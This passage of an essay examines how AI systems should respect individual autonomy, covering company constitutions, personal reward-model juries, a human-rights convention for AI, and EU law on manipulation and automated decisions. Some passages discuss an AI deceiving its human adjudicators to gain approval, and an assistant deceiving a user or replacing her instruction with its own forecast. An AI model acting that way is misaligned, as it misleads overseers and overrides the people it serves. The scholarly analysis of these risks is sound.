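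A protected individual sphere makes this sort of manipulation less rewarding. If the woman's decision to resign is not put to a vote, nobody can take it from her by packing the electorate. Anyone who wanted to control her would have to get the decision removed from the sphere, for instance by persuading a developer to treat religious vocations as a matter of public concern.

### Rules that companies write

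Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has named authors, whereas the collective experiment relied on voters. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and helped revise the whole. Askell and colleagues also credit many other people, inside and outside the company, and several Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move from training the model to follow a simple list of principles towards using a document to teach it how to think.

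Under Coyne's classification, a company that chooses the principles is extending its own judgement, however widely it consults. Outside contributors would have authority only if they represented the public and the company had agreed to be bound by them. The document can still serve users well. Anthropic has published it, so anyone can object to it, and the licence lets anyone reuse the text, so another developer could adopt it. But users of other Anthropic products cannot assume that all of it applies, since Askell and colleagues say that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

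OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. Under that ranking alone, the hospital's order to discourage resignations would override the woman's request for a letter. She is safe only if OpenAI has also given users protections that no developer can switch off. Even then, she has only what Feinberg called home rule, because OpenAI grants those protections and can withdraw them.

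The reason for a rule matters as much as what the rule requires. A company might tell its assistant to send the woman's letter because the decision is hers, because she would approve on reflection, or because most people want assistants to behave this way. When all three reasons support sending it, she cannot tell which one the assistant is following. If the assistant predicts that she will regret resigning, it should warn her and then send the letter under the first reason, but hold it back under the second. If public opinion turns against religious communities, only the third reason would no longer justify sending it. When a text asks only for respect for "autonomy", the model has to infer which reason was intended.

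Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise written rules partly for this kind of looseness in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a successor to the work on moral graphs. They say that constitutions and the Model Spec state values in ordinary language without explaining what a value is, and rely on the model to interpret the words. They think preferences are no better, because a choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure. They want structured descriptions, which they call thick models of value, that record why people care about something. These should help a system distinguish a change of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from one produced by manipulation or outside pressure.

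Carroll and colleagues could not draw that distinction from scores alone when they compared Bob, whom a system converts to conspiracy theories, with Diana, whom it nudges to get off the sofa. But a format that separates real values from slogans, fads and addictions needs some way to tell them apart, and people will disagree about where to draw the line. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. The comparison seems optimistic, because a grammar, unlike these models, does not treat some of what people say as a symptom of social pressure. Edelman and colleagues also describe their approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

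### A jury of personal reward models

Instead of fitting one reward model to everybody's feedback, a developer can fit a separate one to each person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses such models as a jury. The method first finds a small number of dimensions along which people's preferences vary. Let *V* stand for a response's scores on these dimensions, and let *w*<sub>*n*</sub> be a list of weights that records how much person *n* cares about each. Her personal reward model is then

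*R*<sub>*n*</sub> = *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*V*

Finding the dimensions takes a lot of data, but adding a new person only requires estimating their weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to do this. When a request comes in, the language model drafts several responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one.

Freedman's main concern is that values change over time. If researchers had built a widely used AI system in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the day, people now would find it repressive, and it might have slowed that change. Under her method, a developer recruits new jurors at intervals, retires the oldest ones and keeps the dimensions fixed. If opinion can shift by at most *δ* from one period to the next, a jury drawn equally from the last *ω* periods lags behind the present population by at most (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2 on average.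 With five periods, the lag is at most 2*δ*. A longer window gives a larger jury, which represents its period more accurately, but also gives more weight to old opinions. Errors in estimating each juror's weights add to the total error.

To test the idea, Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set by hand how much weight each person gave to six moral dimensions: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the simulated person 86 to 91 per cent of the time. She then drew juries of 30, two hundred times each, to vote on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The table shows which numbered response won most often. Plurality counts first choices, while Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

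| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

Juries from a single century usually chose the same response under all four rules. The mixed jury did so only on the witchcraft question. On the other two questions, the voting rule determined whether the response preferred by sixteenth-century jurors or by twentieth-century jurors won. Modern jurors made up a third of the mixed jury, but their favourite response won none of the three votes. Freedman invented the jurors, so the results are not evidence of real opinion in any century. They do show that giving each person a separate reward model does not protect anyone's view if a vote then reduces all the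 models to one answer.

The same technology could serve an individual more directly if an assistant used only the woman's reward model when writing to her, so that her brother's opinion of convents had no influence. This would suit matters such as tone, length and how much unrequested advice she likes. It is much less suitable for her resignation, because a reward model learned from her past comparisons is another forecast of what she would choose. The model may also reward flattery if the developer fits it to thumbs-up ratings, which were high for risky conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The assistant already has her instruction for the letter, so it does not need to estimate anything.

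### What one user cannot settle

Some AI systems have to produce one result for several people. Freedman mentions systems that moderate online communities, match organ donors with patients and distribute donated food. A kidney can go to only one patient, so an allocation system cannot follow each patient's own view of who should come first. Personalisation may work for choosing which posts each forum member sees, but someone still has to decide whether a post that threatens a member stays up at all. Combining people's views under a public rule makes sense for decisions like these, because no individual has a stronger claim than the others to decide alone.

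Other systems could follow each user's wishes separately, but their effects would reach other people. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine an assistant that faithfully helps its user win votes for a political party. Competition between parties would make such assistants ever more persuasive, which would damage public debate for everyone, including people who never used one. Each user may endorse her own campaign on reflection and still object to the combined effect of all the campaigns.

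A user may be able to settle some matters in a conversation but not others. The woman can decide that she is leaving, how warmly to thank her colleagues and whether to give a reason. But she cannot have the assistant falsely accuse her manager of theft in the letter just because she prefers it. If she then asks for a message to persuade her brother to join the community too, the assistant can help her tell him honestly why she is going, but it should refuse to exploit his fear of losing her, however sincerely she believes that he would thank her later.

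## Human rights as limits on collective preferences about AI

A company that lets a woman decide about her own job can later change its policy, and a representative jury can change its mind. Human rights law is supposed to protect her despite such changes. She may be able to win a case against her government for forbidding her religion, even if the government and all her neighbours dislike it. Some researchers want AI systems to work within similar limits, which would take precedence over both the developer's policy and the public's preferences.

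### From a convention to a rejected plan

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) look for principles that most countries could accept and that are general enough to guide AI systems in unforeseen situations. They choose negative rights, or rights not to be interfered with, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights because the state is the natural provider of things like health care, and requiring every AI system to supply them would make no sense.

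The proposal has five steps:

1. States agree on a convention that lists the protected rights.
2. They designate an adjudication system to apply it, made up of national courts and perhaps a specialised international agency.
3. Conduct, real or hypothetical, complies with human rights if that system would judge that it does.
4. Developers train AI systems to predict these judgements.
5. Before acting, an AI system discards any plan that carries too high a risk of a violation.

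The third step turns abstract treaty language into something a machine can learn. A treaty may say only that everyone has a right to liberty, but a court has to decide specific cases by asking which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. Developers could train a system on past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, along with statutes, legal commentary and ratings of the system's own behaviour. Bajgar and Horenovsky also tried the idea informally on GPT-3, an early language model. They described a plan to show a user conspiracy videos to make his clicks more predictable, much as Bob's system does, and GPT-3 classed it as a violation of freedom of thought. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that the model was reliable.

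The fifth step needs a number, because almost every action carries some risk. Let *R*<sub>max</sub> be the maximum reward a system can earn from its task, and let *p* be the highest probability of a violation the designer will tolerate. The penalty for a violation is then *R*<sub>max</sub>/*p*. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe *p* as the probability that the system respects the right, but the formula deters risky plans only if *p* is the tolerated risk. If the maximum reward is 100 and the tolerated risk is 0.1 per cent, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of a violation has an expected penalty of 1,000, which exceeds the maximum reward. A plan with a 0.05 per cent chance has an expected penalty of 50, so the system may still choose it if it earns at least 50 more than a safe alternative.

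A penalty for violating human rights can outweigh every possible reward only if the reward has a limit. But a limit can make the system choose an option its owner likes less. Suppose the owner wants as many happy descendants as possible. He prefers a 25 per cent chance of 1,000 to a 50 per cent chance of 100, because the expected numbers are 250 and 50. If a designer caps the reward by scoring 1,000 descendants at 99 and 100 descendants at 90, the expected scores become 24.75 and 45, so the system picks the 50 per cent chance of 100. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave this problem open.

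A negative right would protect the woman with the resignation letter from some of what her assistant might do. The assistant would interfere with her decision if it sent a request for leave instead of her letter, or if it deceived her about the community. Merely declining to write the letter would probably not violate a negative right, because she could write it herself. The proposal therefore protects her from being overruled but doesn't entitle her to help. Bajgar and Horenovsky say they are setting a minimum, and that a world in which AI systems always meet it could still fall far short of what people want.

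### Reasons for rights, and their limits

Bajgar and Horenovsky prefer rights to "human values" mainly because countries are more likely to agree on them. People hold very different values, even within one country, but nearly every legal system protects life, bodily integrity and property to some extent. People can also agree on these protections for different reasons, religious or secular, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Institutions already interpret and enforce rights. Because these rights only rule things out, people can still use AI systems for other goals.

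General rights may also be harder to evade than narrow rules. A system barred from its preferred action has a reason to look for the closest alternative that the rule doesn't mention. The short essay *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) proposes making producers liable for violations of the convention, so that there is still a remedy when no specific law foresaw the harm.

Most of these rights are not absolute. When free speech conflicts with privacy, a court weighs the two in the circumstances of the case, and Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI system could learn to imitate this weighing. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute in the sense that a court will always condemn a violation. But the penalty for a violation is finite, so a system can still accept a tiny risk of one. This is weaker than Nozick's view, on which rights rule out some options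 before anyone compares the rest.

Balancing matters in the woman's case because a court might weigh her freedom to leave against her mother's need for support. An assistant that imitated the court would be estimating how much the woman's own decision should count. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that a system in doubt should choose something clearly permissible or ask a human. I think the human to ask here would usually be the woman, though a court might disagree.

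The most serious weakness Bajgar and Horenovsky admit is that a capable system might manipulate the adjudicators. Because its training rewards plans that the adjudicators would approve, the system could gain approval by deceiving them. One possible safeguard is to have the system describe a plan and predict its consequences, and then to decide at random whether it may carry the plan out. If it is allowed to, its trainers score only the accuracy of the prediction. Otherwise, later adjudicators judge the description, and the system has had no chance to influence them by acting. Bajgar and Horenovsky still consider the problem unsolved. They also warn that states might weaken or ignore the convention, and that judges might start making policy.

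### Rights as the part of social preferences on which people agree

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, see rights as a product of what people jointly prefer. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator, from social alignment, in which it serves society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. Since no general method turns people's preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking, they settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one option above another only when society broadly agrees on the ranking. In their view, rights are a common way to express this ordering, because they fix certain entitlements and leave room for disagreement about everything else.

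Suppose the assistant can send the woman's letter, send a request for leave instead, or trick her into staying. Everyone ranks the trick last, but people disagree about the other two. The ordering then rules out the trick but doesn't rank the letter against the request. A system violates social alignment only if it contradicts the ordering, so replacing her letter with a request for leave would not count as a violation. She is better off if people who disagree about what she should do still agree that the decision is hers. Korinek and Balwit allow for such agreement, but her protection then depends on people continuing to agree.

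One suggestion is that near-universal agreement could be enough, which would let the partial ordering cover more options. But this can bring back the cycles that a partial ordering is meant to avoid. For example, ten people could rank ten options arranged in a circle, each starting at a different option and ranking the rest in clockwise order. Nine of the ten would then prefer each option to the next, so a 90 per cent standard would produce a cycle.

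Full agreement can also count against a right. If the siblings who shared an assistant were the whole society, the ordering would follow their unanimous preference and overrule both siblings' rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky also depend on consensus, but they use it to choose which rights go into the convention. The adjudicators can then protect someone whom nearly everyone else wants to overrule.

### Who decides how far a right reaches

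Even so, states write the convention and set up the bodies that interpret it. The woman has the final say on her resignation only if they place it within her individual sphere. A collective therefore determines which decisions her endorsement settles, and it could take this one away from her without voting on her job.

Rights can be entrenched, which makes them harder to change than ordinary laws. If an amendment requires a two-thirds majority, a 60 per cent majority that disapproves of convents cannot remove protection for a woman who chooses convent life. But if she has no protection to begin with, the same rule stops a sympathetic 60 per cent from adding it. Entrenchment therefore preserves whatever limits an earlier collective set. Bajgar and Horenovsky want the convention to remain open to amendment so that it doesn't lock in today's values, as people might once have locked in those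 of the nineteenth century. However, the easier it is to amend, the easier it is to remove protections as well as correct mistakes.

Judicial review lets an individual challenge the majority alone. A court has to hear her arguments and give reasons, and its judges may not have to worry about the next election. In ordinary law, people can accept that a final ruling is binding and still say the court got it wrong. Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition rules this out, because conduct complies with human rights whenever the designated system would say it does. They adopt the definition for practical purposes and make no claim about what rights are morally. But a developer who trains an AI system on the adjudicators' judgements will also train it on their mistakes. Later adjudicators could correct some of these mistakes, though perhaps too late to help her.

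One proposal is that AI systems should avoid conduct that any part of the international system might condemn. This would make it harder for one hostile country to weaken an individual's protection, but it could also backfire. If a single court held that helping people enter strict religious communities violates those people's liberty, cautious AI assistants everywhere might refuse to help.

Support for a right can also rest on overlapping consensus. If Catholics, Confucians and atheists each support a right for their own reasons, it does not depend on any one group's preferences and may survive a change in who holds power. But people often agree on the wording of a right and disagree about what it covers. Bajgar and Horenovsky themselves quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who points out that charters use abstract language to secure agreement and leave disputes about scope for later.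 Agreement is strongest on killing and torture, and much weaker on whether an adult daughter may defy her parents, the sort of case in which a person most needs her own decision to be final.

Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to cooperate, because no government wants AI violating rights autonomously in its streets. That may be true of machines that act on their own, but a government that wants to use AI to change dissidents' minds does not have that reason to cooperate.

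A defender could add that drawing a boundary is different from deciding what happens inside it. A land registry settles the boundaries between gardens without choosing what anybody plants. People can therefore have real authority within a sphere whose limits are publicly drawn, but this does not help someone whose sphere is too small. She can say, with Feinberg, that her sovereignty never depended on a treaty, but to get a remedy she has to persuade the institutions that drew the boundary. None of the replies includes a body that could correct those institutions without being another collective.

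### What existing law protects

The table summarises the main legal provisions that bear on her right.

| Provision | Wording in brief | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | bans manipulative or deceptive AI that distorts decisions and causes significant harm | has applied since February 2025 | the conditions of choosing |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | bans AI that makes realistic intimate images of a person without her explicit consent | has applied since 2 December 2026 | a choice |
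| GDPR, Article 22 | restricts significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing | has applied since May 2018 | the conditions under which others decide about her |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 7 | requires states to adopt measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy | open for signature since September 2024; binding only on states that ratify it, once enough have done so | choices and their conditions, in general terms |
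| ICCPR, Articles 18 and 19 | protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference | in force since 1976 | the conditions of forming a view |

None of these provisions requires anyone to find out what a person would endorse on reflection. Some protect reflection indirectly, by keeping other people from interfering with it.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, beginning with harmful manipulation and deception. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to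 cause significant harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy think tank FPF, stresses that all these conditions must be met together.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, but they show how the Commission reads the law. According to FPF, the guidelines extend the ban to subliminal techniques that influence how people form values and opinions, even if the provider did not intend any manipulation. They exempt lawful persuasion, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. The ban would therefore not cover an assistant that openly argues against resigning.

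Suppose instead that the hospital's assistant falsely tells the woman that the community no longer accepts people of her age, so she keeps her job. The deception leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. But the ban applies only if the deception causes significant financial, physical or psychological harm, and staying in a secure job may cause none. FPF confirms that some manipulation may be acceptable when it does not cause such harm. Her claim against corrupted reflection, however, holds even when the deception leaves her better off.

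Under the ban, the relevant comparison is also with the decision she would have made without the deception, however hasty, rather than with what she would have preferred after a few calm months. If the assistant tricked her into taking a year's leave, it would distort her decision even if she later approved of the leave, though she would then find it harder to show that she had suffered harm.

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A duty for chatbots to disclose that they are automated took effect the same day. Disclosure helps people judge what they are told, but a chatbot that complies can still manipulate them. No widely reported fine or ruling has yet applied the ban on manipulation. After manipulated sexual images connected with the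 Grok tool appeared on X, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

A newer ban on realistic intimate images made without consent comes much closer to letting individuals decide for themselves. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Correctly predicting that someone would have agreed is not enough, and neither is public approval of such images. In Hohfeld's terms, the person depicted has a power that nobody else can exercise for them. Providers are liable if they intend their system to produce these images, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly does so and they lack adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as they can for manipulation. Legislators could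 protect this choice in such detail because it concerns one kind of image of one identifiable person. A similar rule for everything an assistant does on someone's behalf would be much harder to write.

### Automated decisions, autonomy and freedom of thought

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

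In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by calling its output a forecast. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

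The right still doesn't let the person make the decision. If a bank employee properly considers the woman's application and rejects it, Article 22 no longer applies, although she had no more say than if the decision had been automated. It is less clear whether the article covers her own assistant. If the assistant sent a request for leave based on its forecast, she might argue that it had made an automated decision with significant effects on her. But the article was written for decisions such as refusals of credit, and a court could reasonably see the assistant as a tool that malfunctioned. FPF points out that "significant effect" here is broader than "significant harm" in the AI Act, so she would not have to show that the leave was bad for her. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, which would make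 it read less like an individual right.

The Council of Europe's AI convention explicitly mentions individual autonomy, which its explanatory report describes as people's capacity to make their own choices, including without coercion. That would cover both the woman's decision and the conditions in which she makes it, but Article 7 leaves each state to choose its measures. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It has no court of its own, so she would depend on whatever remedy her country provides. It also gives states more discretion in how they apply it to private companies, which make most assistants, than to public authorities.

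The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty, in principle protects freedom of thought absolutely. It lets states limit only how people manifest their religion, for example to protect public safety. A state may therefore never limit a woman's belief that she should live as a nun, though it may limit her joining a religious community on such grounds.

In Kang v. Republic of Korea (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, reviewed South Korea's practice of offering political prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their views. It found that this discriminatory system violated the rights to freedom of thought and to hold opinions. The committee did not have to decide whether Kang's opinions were well considered or whether he would have been glad to lose them. An AI system that gradually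 changes a willing user's opinions is a harder case, since she is not a prisoner and may enjoy the conversations. The covenant also binds states, so she would have to argue that her government failed to protect her from the company that provides the system.

### Proposed rights over one's own mind

Because these provisions leave gaps, some writers have proposed more specific rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a right to mental security, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI systems. They also cite Ienca and Andorno, who in 2017 proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity in response to technologies that can read or alter brain activity. The right to cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use such technologies. The right to mental integrity would protect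 them from harmful interference with their minds, and the right to psychological continuity would protect them from changes to their identity that they did not agree to.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects "physical and mental integrity", and Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. However, that case concerned data from a headset, whereas an AI assistant can influence someone through words alone.

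A right not to be lied to would be the easiest of these to apply to an assistant. The woman would not have to show that she was harmed, and a court would not need a theory of her true self. But this right would not cover an assistant that told her only true things that all supported one side. Psychological continuity could cover that kind of gradual influence, but the word "continuity" favours the person she already is. A right against every unapproved change of character would restrict good teachers and could produce the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Mental integrity raises the question of which influences give people reasons and which bypass their judgement, which Ratoff tries to answer with an account of mental autonomy.

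### A right to take part in governing AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI" that is mainly collective. They regard AI as infrastructure that affects everyone, and borrow from the French theorist Henri Lefebvre, who argued that residents should have a right to shape their city. Existing rights to an explanation or to contest a decision let an individual respond to what a system has done. The Right to AI, which they call a "power right", would let communities help set a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks from the start.

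Mushkani and colleagues give four arguments for it. First, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Second, systems built without involving minorities are likely to misrepresent them. Third, a few companies that control what everyone reads could narrow what people are able to think. Fourth, the public produces the data from which companies build AI, so it should share control over the result. The third argument, about what they call epistemic autonomy, is the closest to a right over one's own reflection, although they apply it to communities as well as individuals.

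They describe four levels of participation. People may be only consumers, give feedback to a company that keeps control, rely on government regulation, or govern AI systems themselves through bodies such as citizens' assemblies and data trusts. In one of their nine case studies, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for distributing donations. In tests on historical data, the algorithm sent more donations to organisations serving poorer areas with limited access to food than human decision-makers had. Shared control makes sense for distributing donations, as it does for allocating donor kidneys.

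Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can invite people to take part without giving them any power, and that critics expect local bodies to lack expertise or entrench local prejudices. They answer that communities could set the values and leave technical matters to specialists, and that citizen bodies would work alongside central regulation. This does not protect the woman from her own community, since a citizens' assembly in her town could vote to have AI assistants discourage people from joining religious orders.

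Collective participation is more useful for deciding where individual autonomy should end. If a collective has to draw that boundary, it should include governments and companies, but also people who have left secure jobs for convents and the relatives who depended on them. They are more likely to see that a rule requiring notice to dependants is fair, or that a rule requiring a family's approval would take the decision away from the woman who wants to join a convent.
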